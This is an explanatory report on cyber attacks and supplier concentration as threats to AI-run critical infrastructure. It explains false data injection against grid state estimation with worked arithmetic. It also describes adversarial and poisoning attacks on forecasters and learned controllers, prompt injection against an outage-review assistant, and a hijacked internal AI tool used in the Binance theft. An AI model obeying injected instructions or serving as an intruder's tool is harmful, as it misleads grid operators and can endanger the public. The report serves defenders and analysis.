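# Cyber attacks and supplier concentration as threats to infrastructure run with AI

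## How infrastructure came to rely on software, AI and a few suppliers

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, transport, hospitals, payments and food distribution. All of them now use computers to run physical equipment, and many also rent computing and AI from outside companies. This exposes them to two threats. In a cyber attack, someone breaks into the computers to stop or damage the service. Supplier concentration means that many services depend on one or a few companies, so a fault at one supplier can stop many services even without an attacker. The threats also combine, since an intruder who breaks into a widely used supplier may reach its customers through it.

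Operational technology is the computers and software that monitor and steer physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and freezers. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, it is used in all sixteen sectors that the US government classes as critical. For a long time outsiders could hardly reach it, because it ran on specialised hardware, used its makers' own communication formats and had no link to an office network. Then operators replaced mechanical and analogue controls with digital ones, largely because these cost less and performed better. They also adopted ordinary computers and network standards so that managers could see production figures and engineers could work remotely. NIST judges the newer systems to be significantly less isolated from the outside world than the ones they replaced.

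### One power station, from the valve to the cloud

In a gas-fired power station, a sensor measures how fast the turbine is spinning and sends the figure to an industrial controller, a small, rugged computer that switches machinery on or off or adjusts it. The common type is called a programmable logic controller, or PLC. The controller compares the speed with a target and opens or closes the fuel valve slightly. The speed changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. Control loops like this one take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes per cycle and run without human action, and the fastest are too quick for a person to control by hand.

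Operators in the control room, one level up, watch speeds, temperatures and alarms on screens, change the controllers' targets, and can take over by hand. The station's control system also exchanges data with the power grid's control centre, which has to match the output of many stations to what customers are using at that moment. In an example from NIST, such a centre collects readings from remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds. The station's control system is usually connected to the company's office network as well.

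The cloud is separate from all of this. It is computing that a company rents in a provider's data centres, and the station might use it to store years of sensor readings and have a supplier's software search them for signs of wear. Providers group their data centres into regions, each covering one area, and divide each region into availability zones, which are separate sites meant to back each other up. Running a service in two zones protects it against a fire at one site, but much less against a fault in software that the whole region shares.

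In principle, then, the station can lose the cloud and keep generating, because the control loop for the valve runs on site. In practice, this depends on details that few people check until something breaks, such as which services the plant shares with its office network. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, lists the directory that checks staff logins, the time signal and the backup store among the services commonly shared. If the directory goes down, operators may be unable to log in to run a turbine that is working normally.

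Resilience is the ability to keep a service going during a failure and to restore it quickly afterwards. NIST recommends designing systems that can move in a controlled way from full automation to a state in which operators do more of the work, and then to no automation. The last state, manual fallback, means running the service by hand when its software is unavailable or untrustworthy, which requires people who still know how to do it.

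### What AI does, and how it becomes a danger

An AI-managed system is a service in which AI forecasts, recommends or carries out operating decisions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other bodies distinguish these roles in much the same way in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. In their worked example, which suits the power station well, an AI model forecasts failures 30 days ahead from a generator's sensor and maintenance records, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies warn that a bad forecast could lead the owner to replace equipment too early, which is a modest risk.

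If the software goes further and recommends shutting the generator down on Sunday and moving its load to a neighbour, it is advising, and an engineer can still refuse. If it changes the generator's settings itself, it is acting, and a mistake affects the machine before anyone has checked it. The agencies tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They say operators mostly use simpler predictive models near the machinery and typically keep language models on the business side, though control rooms have begun to test them as advisers. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills they need to fall back on manual operation.

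AI enters the subject in three ways, and only two of them need an attacker.

Attackers also use AI. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using AI to carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human involvement, and that critical infrastructure had been among the targets since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that, in some incidents covered by an earlier FBI alert, attackers went from picking a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes an advisory on attacks against one maker's industrial controllers, in which US agencies wrote that AI-generated scripts had sharply reduced the expertise and time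 required.

An attacker can also mislead an AI tool that an operator relies on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and the operator, tired and under time pressure, accepts it. The scenario shows why having a person approve the AI's recommendations is only a partial safeguard, since that person sees the same corrupted information as the software.

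The remaining danger is that losing a shared AI service would stop many operators at once. Thapa and colleagues point out that an AI system depends on a long chain of data, model files, cloud providers and update channels, and that a compromise anywhere in the chain can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. They are writing about tampering, but an ordinary outage spreads through the same chain. Some equipment makers now sell controls with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can run without the supplier's cloud.

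### How an attack on a physical service unfolds

Most attacks on physical services pass through the same general stages, and there is a defence for each.

Attackers usually get in through a stolen staff password, a supplier's maintenance link, or a controller connected to the internet without proper protection. NIST recommends having fewer of these entry points and guarding them better. Its measures include a second proof of identity for remote access and separate accounts for the plant and the office, so that a stolen office password doesn't work in the control room.

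An intruder who gets into a plant's office network still has to reach the controls to stop a turbine, and separating the two networks is meant to prevent that. NIST suggests gateways that let data flow in one direction only, so that production figures can leave the plant and nothing can come back. ASD's ACSC also wants operators to be able to cut vital systems off completely. Its sample plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company does this in steps. The company first blocks staff who work remotely, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between office and plant, then the less important links to other utilities, and finally everything else. The centre acknowledges that under isolation staff must do by hand what systems used to do for each other, neighbouring utilities lose data they rely on, security updates fall behind, and people start carrying files in on memory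 sticks, which can be infected.

An attacker who reaches the controls can disturb the process by changing settings, silencing alarms or keeping operators from seeing what is happening. Zonouz (2026) reports in *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights* that he and his colleagues at Georgia Tech have demonstrated malicious software that gives harmful commands to equipment while sending the control room false readings that look normal. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Whatever worked on the main system will probably work on an identical backup. Better protection comes from safeguards the attacker cannot change remotely, such as safety systems that run separately and shut the machine down, a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming of a controller, or a technician who reads the gauge in person.

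In the last stage, attackers slow recovery, for instance by wiping software that the operator needs for a restart. Operators can defend against this with offline backups, spare parts and practice. In May 2026 guidance reported by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA told operators to assume that in a conflict their telecoms, internet and supplier links would be unreliable and attackers would already have some access to the plant. It asked them to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months", and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. A plant that can run by hand for only a single shift is far from meeting this standard.

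### Failing together and failing in turn

In a common-mode failure, several services fail together because they share a weakness or a supplier, just as two alarm clocks plugged into one socket both stop when a fuse blows. In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next through a dependency. NIST gives the example of a grid operator that loses the radio network carrying its control signals. A large generating unit goes offline as a result, the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout, and refineries and water treatment works that need the power also stop.

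Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make a backup system much less useful. Suppose two systems each fail on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both are down on one day in ten thousand. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, both are down on about one day in a thousand.

Infrastructure sites may share a supplier or a technology. Technical uniformity means that many sites use the same equipment, software or settings, whoever owns them. Zonouz describes how industrial controllers from several manufacturers contain the same free encryption software, OpenSSL, so one flaw in it can open all of them to the same method of attack. A utility that buys from three of these makers has reduced its supplier concentration but may be just as exposed to such a flaw. Customers can also share a supplier without using the same equipment. The FBI alert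 on AI-driven intrusions mentions a compromise affecting customers of a single cloud backup service, after which someone attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Those customers need not have had any equipment in common, and a second supplier would have helped them in a way that it would not help the utility.

It is unclear whether concentration increases the total harm from failures, because a large supplier can also afford better defences. Some regulators have responded to concentration by naming critical third parties, which are outside suppliers that they supervise directly because many regulated firms depend on them.

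### The N-1 rule and its limits

Power engineers were planning for the loss of components long before anyone worried about cloud providers, and their main tool is the N-1 rule. It requires a grid with N components in service to keep running safely after losing any one of them. European Union law applies the rule to a list of possible failures, which engineers call contingencies. After any one of these, the remaining equipment must adapt without breaching its safety limits. Grid operators must test the list by computer simulation at least every 15 minutes.

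The rule reduces usable capacity. Suppose three identical lines feed a city, each able to carry 500 megawatts and sharing the load evenly. Together they could deliver 1,500 megawatts, but the operator may plan on only 1,000, because two lines must be able to carry the full load if the third trips.

The rule counts components, not suppliers. The EU text defines an ordinary contingency as the loss of a single branch or a single source of power. Several simultaneous failures with a common cause are an "exceptional contingency", and operators must add to their list those that an agreed method identifies. A faulty update or an attack that hits the same controller at twenty substations would belong in that category, provided that someone had thought of it beforehand. The law covers the loss of software tools separately. If an operator loses its monitoring, switching or analysis tools for more than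 30 minutes, the grid is legally in an emergency state, even if every line is intact.

The grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 even though planning checks, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, had found no N-1 violations. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, did not list a cyber attack among the causes it published after an expert investigation. The grid collapsed because voltage rose too high. Generators help to hold voltage down, but they disconnect automatically to protect themselves when it passes a limit, and each disconnection pushes the voltage up for those still connected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the timeline. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 across five provinces.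 By 12:33:21 the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, Digital Substation reports.

*The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, attributes the collapse to a build-up of events that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It blames power plants that disconnected when they should not have, or that failed to control voltage as the rules require. Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in that explanation. The European panel, whose chairs came from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout, confirmed both faults and found others closer to the operator's own work, including voltage-control equipment that staff had to switch by hand and could not connect in time. It also found that Spain's renewable plants were running in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Plants with many different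 owners therefore shared the same technical setup, and a test that removes one plant at a time is a poor way to find such uniformity.

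## AI in control rooms and how attackers can mislead it

The N-1 test is only as reliable as the estimate of the grid's state that it starts from. Control rooms make that estimate from readings that arrive every few seconds, and staff increasingly use AI to interpret it or to forecast what will happen next. The harm an attacker could do by misleading the AI depends on what operators let it do. On most grids, it still forecasts or advises, and people take the action.

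### What AI does on the grid today

Forecasting is the most familiar use of AI in control rooms. Grids store little electricity, so operators must schedule power stations in advance to match demand. AI predicts demand from weather, holidays and past behaviour, and also predicts wind and solar output. The same approach can estimate how much power a line can safely carry as the weather changes. A line can carry more on a cool, windy day, but operators have traditionally used one cautious limit for all conditions. Forecasts determine how much spare generation is ready when demand jumps, even though they don't operate equipment directly.

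*AI for the Grid*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them.

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States, uses AI advice every day. Owners of power plants and lines send it requests to take equipment out of service, and its analysts check that the grid can spare the equipment. More than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for lines come in every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a system that his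 company, the software maker OATI, built with the operator to speed up this work. The system has several AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with many steps. One reviews the next day's requests overnight and flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. The overnight review covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes.

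This system advises reviewers, who can see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro gives figures for time saved but none for how often the agents pass a request they should have flagged. When an audience asked how to test for such misses, the panel he reports on recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people as a second check. That check may be weak, because a reviewer with hundreds of requests will probably start with the flagged ones, so a dangerous request that the software passed as routine could get the least attention.

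The operator is also testing AI that forecasts spare capacity in each part of its western region. This work is at an early stage, and the operator is checking the results against older statistical methods before drawing conclusions.

Research laboratories have built assistants with a broader role. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) present eGridGPT, a platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory meant to help operators who have too much to monitor. They estimate that in an emergency like the Texas winter storm of 2021, a control room could receive more than 100,000 alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 normally. An operator would ask eGridGPT a question in plain language, and the software would write a short program to run the right simulation. If the result showed outages spreading, it would run more simulations to look for a remedy,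 such as moving generation elsewhere. It would then test the remedy on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that takes in live data, and the operator would decide what to do.

GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, is also an adviser. A language model coordinates specialist agents, including one that schedules generation and another that simulates a hurricane to find equipment that might fail. Established engineering tools, not the language model, do all the calculations. The researchers tested it on standard grid models with several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and report consistently correct results. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, offers a similar assistant for interpreting alarms, which this year gained "basic suggested actions". It can run on a local server with no internet connection, so it would keep working if its operator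 lost an outside AI supplier.

None of these tools opens a circuit breaker. The closest thing to AI that operates equipment is built into the equipment itself. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping a machine in a known safe state.

### Why a consistency check can miss false readings

Some of the readings a control room receives are wrong, because meters fail and signals drop out. The control room's software therefore checks the readings against each other using the physics of the grid, which engineers call state estimation. An attacker who falsifies readings has to get past this check.

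Suppose three identical power lines join towns A, B and C in a triangle. Power flows along a line because its two ends differ in voltage angle, much as water flows because of a difference in pressure. Because the lines are identical, this means the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The true flows are 100 megawatts from A to B, 50 from B to C and 150 from A to C. If an attacker changes the B–C reading to 90, the software flags a bad reading, since 100 plus 90 is not 150. If the attacker also changes the A–C reading to 190, the readings add up again, and operators see town C using 280 megawatts instead of 200. Similar changes in the other direction could make an overloaded line appear to be within its limit.

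In general, the readings form a list *z*, the unknown voltage angles form a list *x*, and a table of numbers *H* describes the layout of the grid, so that *z* = *Hx* plus small measurement errors. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, *z* − *Hx̂*, is too large. Suppose an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of false shifts in the angles. The best estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the mismatch becomes *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), which equals *z* − *Hx̂*. This is the same mismatch as without the attack, so the attack does not set off the alarm.

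Liu, Ning and Reiter published this result in 2009 in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* and demonstrated it in simulations of standard test grids. The attacker needs to know the grid's layout and control every meter whose reading has to change. Each extra meter makes the attack harder because it adds another reading that has to be consistent with the others.

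Protecting the right meters restores the check. An attacker cannot alter a protected reading, for instance because the meter signs its data cryptographically or because a second reading travels over a separate link. In the triangle, protecting only the A–C reading is not enough, because the attacker can report 60 for A–B and 90 for B–C, which still add up to 150. If A–B is protected as well, the B–C reading must be 50, and any other figure sets off the alarm.

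Two protected readings suffice here because the triangle has two unknowns, the angles at two of the towns relative to the third. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) that, on any grid, a defender must protect as many readings as there are unknowns, and that this many is enough if they are well chosen. The model of the western North American grid that Choi and colleagues use has 15,973 nodes, so complete protection would take nearly 16,000 trustworthy readings. Protecting fewer still helps, since each protected reading rules out some of the false pictures.

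If the estimated state of the grid contains errors, an AI tool that relies on it will use those errors too. Testing the AI's advice on a digital twin does not solve this if the twin starts from the same readings, because it will accurately simulate a grid in the wrong state. Choi and colleagues also propose a generative model that would fill in missing readings from patterns in past data and move away from the traditional equations. It is hard to say whether such a model would be easier or harder to fool, but it might well accept false readings that resemble those of a normal day.

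### Tests on forecasters and learned controllers

A demand forecaster is more exposed than state estimation in one respect, because no law of physics connects its inputs, such as tomorrow's temperature, with today's flow on a line. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and Zhang simulated an attacker who knew nothing about the forecasting model or the grid and could only falsify the temperatures that the forecaster collected from an online weather service. The attacker could still push the demand forecast in either direction. The operator would then either pay for generation that nobody needed or have too little and cut customers off. Comparing several weather services with the utility's own thermometers would make the attack much harder at little cost.

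Learned controllers choose actions, so misleading one does more direct harm. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), by Pan, Lee and colleagues, tested winning entries from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in which AI programs keep a simulated grid running. The team trained a second AI to alter the grid data that a controller received so that the controller would make damaging choices. This worked against several winners, including in trials where the attacking AI had no access to the controller's inner workings. The researchers also trained controllers against such an attacker from the start, and these held up better. This training gives less assurance against tampering that the designers did not anticipate.

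These tests are old by the standards of AI, and all of them used simulated grids. The assistants now reaching control rooms are a different kind of software, and their developers have mostly studied other questions about them. Argonne evaluated GridMind for accuracy, speed and reliability on genuine data, which does not show how it would perform if someone deliberately falsified the data. Taking every number from a tested engineering tool guards against numbers invented by a language model, but the tool will still use a false temperature if it is given one.

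### Corrupted training data, hidden instructions and hijacked accounts

False readings mislead the AI only while the attacker keeps sending them, but corrupted training data has a more lasting effect. A demand forecaster learns from years of records. If someone alters them so that very cold Sunday nights appear to have low demand, the model will underestimate demand on the next such night. It will work normally on every other night, so ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. False readings can also become training data if the operator retrains the model on recent history. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data for accuracy, and to watch for manipulation while they do it. The grid specialists on Khuhro's panel were warier of continuous retraining on live conditions because a control room needs to be able to reproduce and validate what its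 software does. In either case, keeping a sealed copy of the original data and running a simple traditional forecast alongside the model would help to expose tampering.

Language models have a weakness that older forecasting software lacks. They receive both instructions and information as text and do not reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. An assistant that reviews outage requests reads text that other companies wrote, and someone who could slip a sentence into a request might get the assistant to leave that request off its list of concerns. In the hypothetical case from Thapa and colleagues, the grid assistant went wrong because its sources contained false information, but an injected instruction can work even when every fact in the document is true.

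Telling the model to disregard commands in documents is not a reliable defense. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said on the same panel that language models can ignore instructions and invent data. EPRI's alarm assistant keeps operational data separate from the language model, which limits what a misled model can alter. GridMind protects its numbers by relying on engineering tools. In both designs, the language model still has some influence over which question gets answered and what the operator reads first.

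The most direct method is to take over the accounts and tools that an agent uses. An agent needs logins to fetch data and permission to run programs, and an intruder who controls the agent can do anything it is allowed to do. If the agent only reads and advises, the intruder can distort its advice and learn, for example, which lines will be out of service next month. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage to machinery. If the agent can change settings, the intruder can change them too.

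### The Binance theft of October 2026

Hackers used a financial company's own AI tool against it in this way in October 2026. On the 29th they stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Binance's incident report describes a campaign of several months, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) sets it out step by step.

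In June a Binance engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed tampered software instead. The security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the hackers had learned his role and the names of his colleagues. In September another engineer interviewed for a fake job. He downloaded code onto his work computer as a test assignment, and malware in it got past Binance's protection tools. On 20 October the hackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the computers of two more engineers, including the one they had targeted in June. His computer held a stored permission for launching programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers launched their own program and reached the service that approves transfers.

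Partner companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals, promised to cover its users' losses, and began restoring withdrawals in phases on 1 November. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during the year, many of which used similar methods.

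The AI tool's role is not entirely clear. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* attributes the incident to a flaw in the tool. Binance referred to "compromised internal AI tooling", which could equally describe a working tool that attackers misused. An update can repair a flaw, but if the tool worked as intended, the only way to prevent a repeat is to limit what it can do.

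Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked AI tool the new element in the attack. Security specialists mostly discuss hackers who use AI, for example to write attack software, and pay less attention to the AI that companies install for themselves. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* gives his argument that the other steps needed no language model: an infected package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to launch programs. His list is persuasive, and it also shows how many ordinary precautions might have stopped the attack. He recommends, for instance, that engineers run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, and that companies promise not to punish staff who report such an incident, since an employee may be reluctant to admit to job-hunting on a work computer.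 The AI tool may be less novel than it looks, because an ordinary remote-administration program with access to the same computers could perhaps have served the hackers as well.

No operator of a power grid, water system or other physical infrastructure appears to have reported a similar intrusion. Comparing the Binance hack with the California outage system suggests one reason an intrusion into infrastructure might do less harm. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi pointed out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. By Khuhro's account, an intruder in the outage system could read plans and distort reports, but a reviewer would still have to approve the outage. This protection depends on the operator keeping the approval step.

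### The four principles of December 2025

CISA and ASD's ACSC, together with their partner agencies, organised their guidance on AI in operational technology around four principles.

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how it fails and train staff to check its output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own eyes and ears.
2. **Consider whether to use it.** Operators should first ask if an established tool would do the job. If they do buy AI, the contract should let them switch AI features off, and should oblige the supplier to tell them if it learns that the product can give improper advice.
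3. **Establish governance and assurance.** This means clear responsibility for each system, trials on test equipment before live use, and set thresholds at which the plant goes back to control without AI.
4. **Build in oversight and fail-safes.** Operators should log what goes into and comes out of the AI, give it an identity in the logs that nobody could confuse with a member of staff, and plan how to bypass or replace it during an incident.

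Some of this applies directly to the Binance case, because an AI tool with its own identity and a narrow, known job is easier to catch when it starts accessing engineers' computers. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends selected data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back, so an intruder who took over the tool would still be outside the plant's systems. This works well for forecasting and advice, but it cannot fully protect an AI that has to adjust machinery, because commands must then travel into the plant. For those systems, the agencies rely instead on safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person must intervene.

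The guidance is voluntary. It lists two newer attacks, prompt injection and data poisoning, as risks but explains neither in detail. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that it is unclear whether methods for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for industrial plants. An operator who followed every recommendation would limit the damage from a misled AI and recover sooner, but might not notice that someone had misled it.

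### Human operators as a barrier

People are known for weakening computer security by clicking on bad links, and the Binance hackers got in by deceiving two engineers. But Lohn (2025) writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that although humans may be a weak link, "they are difficult to control digitally". An attacker who wants an operator to shut down a healthy generator has to deceive or pressure that person, who may hesitate, phone a colleague or report the matter. If an AI agent makes the decision, the attacker can manipulate it entirely through the network, and the same method may then work on every other site that runs the same agent.

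Lohn's second point is that automation may leave no manual way to run a system after an attack. It may remove the controls themselves, as in his examples of a vehicle with no steering wheel and an industrial system with no console. Where the console survives, the staff may have forgotten how to use it. Automation can therefore remove the barrier and the manual fallback together, and the loss may go unnoticed for years because nothing tests it.

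He also sees ways AI could help defenders. Replacing people removes a weakness that attackers can exploit, as well as a barrier to attacks. An AI system that contains most of what it needs may also require fewer outside connections, which could let some operators disconnect their plants from the internet entirely. But he warns that attackers may be able to cause disruption by tricking defensive AI into disconnecting systems or shutting down processes. Binance responded to the theft by expanding its AI monitoring for unusual behaviour. If an electricity company let similar software cut off equipment automatically, rather than only raise alerts, it would give attackers a new way to switch the equipment off.

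To be an effective barrier, a person needs an independent source of information, enough time to consult it, and the authority to refuse. The tired operator in Thapa and colleagues' scenario, who saw only what the AI saw, was hardly a barrier. The reviewers in California have a real chance of catching a misleading report because they can examine the evidence behind it, though the volume of requests makes this harder. An operator with 100,000 alarms in a day has very little chance of doing so.

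A collapse as fast as the one in Spain and Portugal leaves no time for people to step in, so the safeguard has to be another machine that the AI cannot reprogram. Human judgement matters most in slower matters, such as whether a line can come out of service next week, and control rooms have begun to take advice from AI on such decisions.

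## Attacks on power grids: Poland in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026

In the best-documented attacks on power grids, hackers relied on passwords that nobody had changed, poorly protected remote-access equipment, and software written to destroy data. Hackers have caused blackouts without using AI or having to deceive an AI system.

Ukraine suffered the first blackouts caused by cyber attacks. In December 2015 attackers got into the office networks of electricity distribution companies, moved on to the control centres and switched off substations. About 230,000 people lost power, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland’s power grid*. Crews restored supply within about six hours, largely because they could still drive to the substations and work the switches by hand, the kind of fallback that Lohn fears automation will remove. In December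 2016 an attack on a single transmission substation cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. AI played no known part in either attack. In 2015 people operated the control-room computers remotely, and in 2016 a program called Industroyer sent the switching commands by following fixed instructions.

The security company ESET attributes both attacks to Sandworm, a group that investigators commonly identify as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped the group from using a new version of Industroyer against another energy company.

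On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturer. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published the main account, its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, in January 2026. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because the attackers wanted only to destroy and demanded no ransom. In August it disclosed another target, a smaller heat plant.

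### Thirty wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation, usually unstaffed, that raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts. The regional network company, called the distribution system operator, monitors and controls each substation through a remote terminal unit, a type of industrial controller that sends readings and receives commands. The attackers damaged equipment in the substations, but the turbines and panels kept generating.

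Every site had the same make of firewall, which also let maintenance staff log in from outside. Anyone on the internet could reach its login page, which required only a password and not the second proof of identity that NIST recommends. Some of the firewalls had run for long periods with known security flaws. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers entered each site, because the attackers had erased every firewall's records by resetting it to factory settings. Many of the farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but the firewall enforced the divisions and the attackers had administrator access to it.

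Once inside, the attackers mostly used the equipment's default passwords. At most of the farms, they used these to log in to the controllers and replace the built-in software with a corrupted copy, which made the controllers restart endlessly. Newer versions of these controllers can check whether an update is genuine, but none of the farms that had this feature had switched it on, and a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway. At farms with a different manufacturer's controllers, the attackers deleted all the files. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect an electrical fault and isolate it. The maker's recommended set-up would have closed the account they used.

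To slow repairs, the attackers reset the small converters that connect older equipment to the network, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. At least some of this was automated. The attack went through the devices on a network in order of address and stopped at the first one where it failed, so one well-secured device could protect those after it. The attackers also wiped the computers that display a substation's condition if these still had the installer's standard password. If the password had been changed, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

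The farms kept generating power because they did not need the messages that the destroyed controllers carried to and from the network company. But the company could no longer monitor or control the sites, as CISA stressed in an alert that CyberScoop reported, so it had no normal way to order a farm to reduce its output. The network companies' own systems were unharmed. These companies generally require farms to communicate with them over a simple serial connection, which CERT Polska says makes it harder to attack the company through a hacked substation.

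The attackers' access might have let them stop the farms from generating. CERT Polska reports that this would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, even if all 30 sites had gone offline together. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* gives a second-hand estimate that the attacks affected 1.2 gigawatts of generating capacity, or roughly 5% of national output. Spread evenly over 30 sites, that would be 40 megawatts each, which a grid operator would not worry about losing, but the total is as large as a big power station.

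The finding applies only to the conditions of that day, because a grid already under strain, like the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, can withstand less. A grid that can withstand the loss of 30 farms in a winter storm might not withstand the same loss on a mild, sunny day, when wind and solar supply much more of the electricity.

### The large heat plant and the manufacturer

A combined heat and power plant generates electricity and pipes the leftover heat to homes. The attack on the large Polish plant began long before December. CERT Polska found signs of intruders from March 2025 onwards, and many of the computers they explored had names indicating they were part of the industrial control system. In July the intruders copied the directory that holds the accounts and encrypted passwords of the whole organisation. Security software had already flagged a probable attempt to steal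 passwords, but the intrusion continued. The activity resumed late in the year, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both phases.

Remote access again did not require a second proof of identity. Some staff had also stored their passwords in the remote-access system, so an intruder who logged in as them could move to a computer inside the network without entering anything else.

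On 29 December the attackers used their control of the directory to launch a wiper, a program that destroys files, on computers across the organisation. The plant's antivirus software did not recognise it, but another layer of protection detected it by monitoring decoy files that no legitimate program has reason to change. That layer stopped the wiper on more than 100 computers where it had already started. ESET, which makes that layer, found that the attackers rewrote the wiper twice that day and probably failed each time. They did overwrite parts of the disks on at least one server by another method.

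Heat and electricity supply continued, largely because of the decoy files but also because of the type of attack. ESET found nothing in the wiper that could operate industrial equipment, so it threatened the plant's computers more directly than its boilers. Losing those computers could still have made the plant hard to run, and the intruders' months of interest in the control system suggest they intended to do more.

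Officials have described the danger differently. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* cites a senior Polish minister's remark that the country had come "very close" to a blackout, while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* gives 500,000 as the number of people who could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million is for heating customers, and its analysis of the grid supports Tusk's account. Losing heat in a snowstorm would have been the more serious threat.

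The manufacturer had no connection with the energy companies, and CERT Polska thinks the attackers chose it because it was easy to attack. Its firewall once had a known flaw, and someone had stolen the device's settings and posted them on a criminal forum. The attackers then made the firewall send them an administrator's password every week, so changing the password would not have shut them out. With this access, they reached the company's directory and sent out a second wiper from there. CERT Polska has not published how much data the company lost.

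This second wiper is the only part of the Polish attacks in which AI is known to have played a role, and the role was small. CERT Polska concludes that a large language model probably wrote most of the script. The function that destroys files differs in style from the rest and contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. It overwrites about two-thirds of each file, presumably to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting the whole file would have been faster. Using AI did help the attackers in one way, whether or not they intended it, because the script has no distinctive features that investigators could use to work out who was responsible.

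### The smaller heat plant

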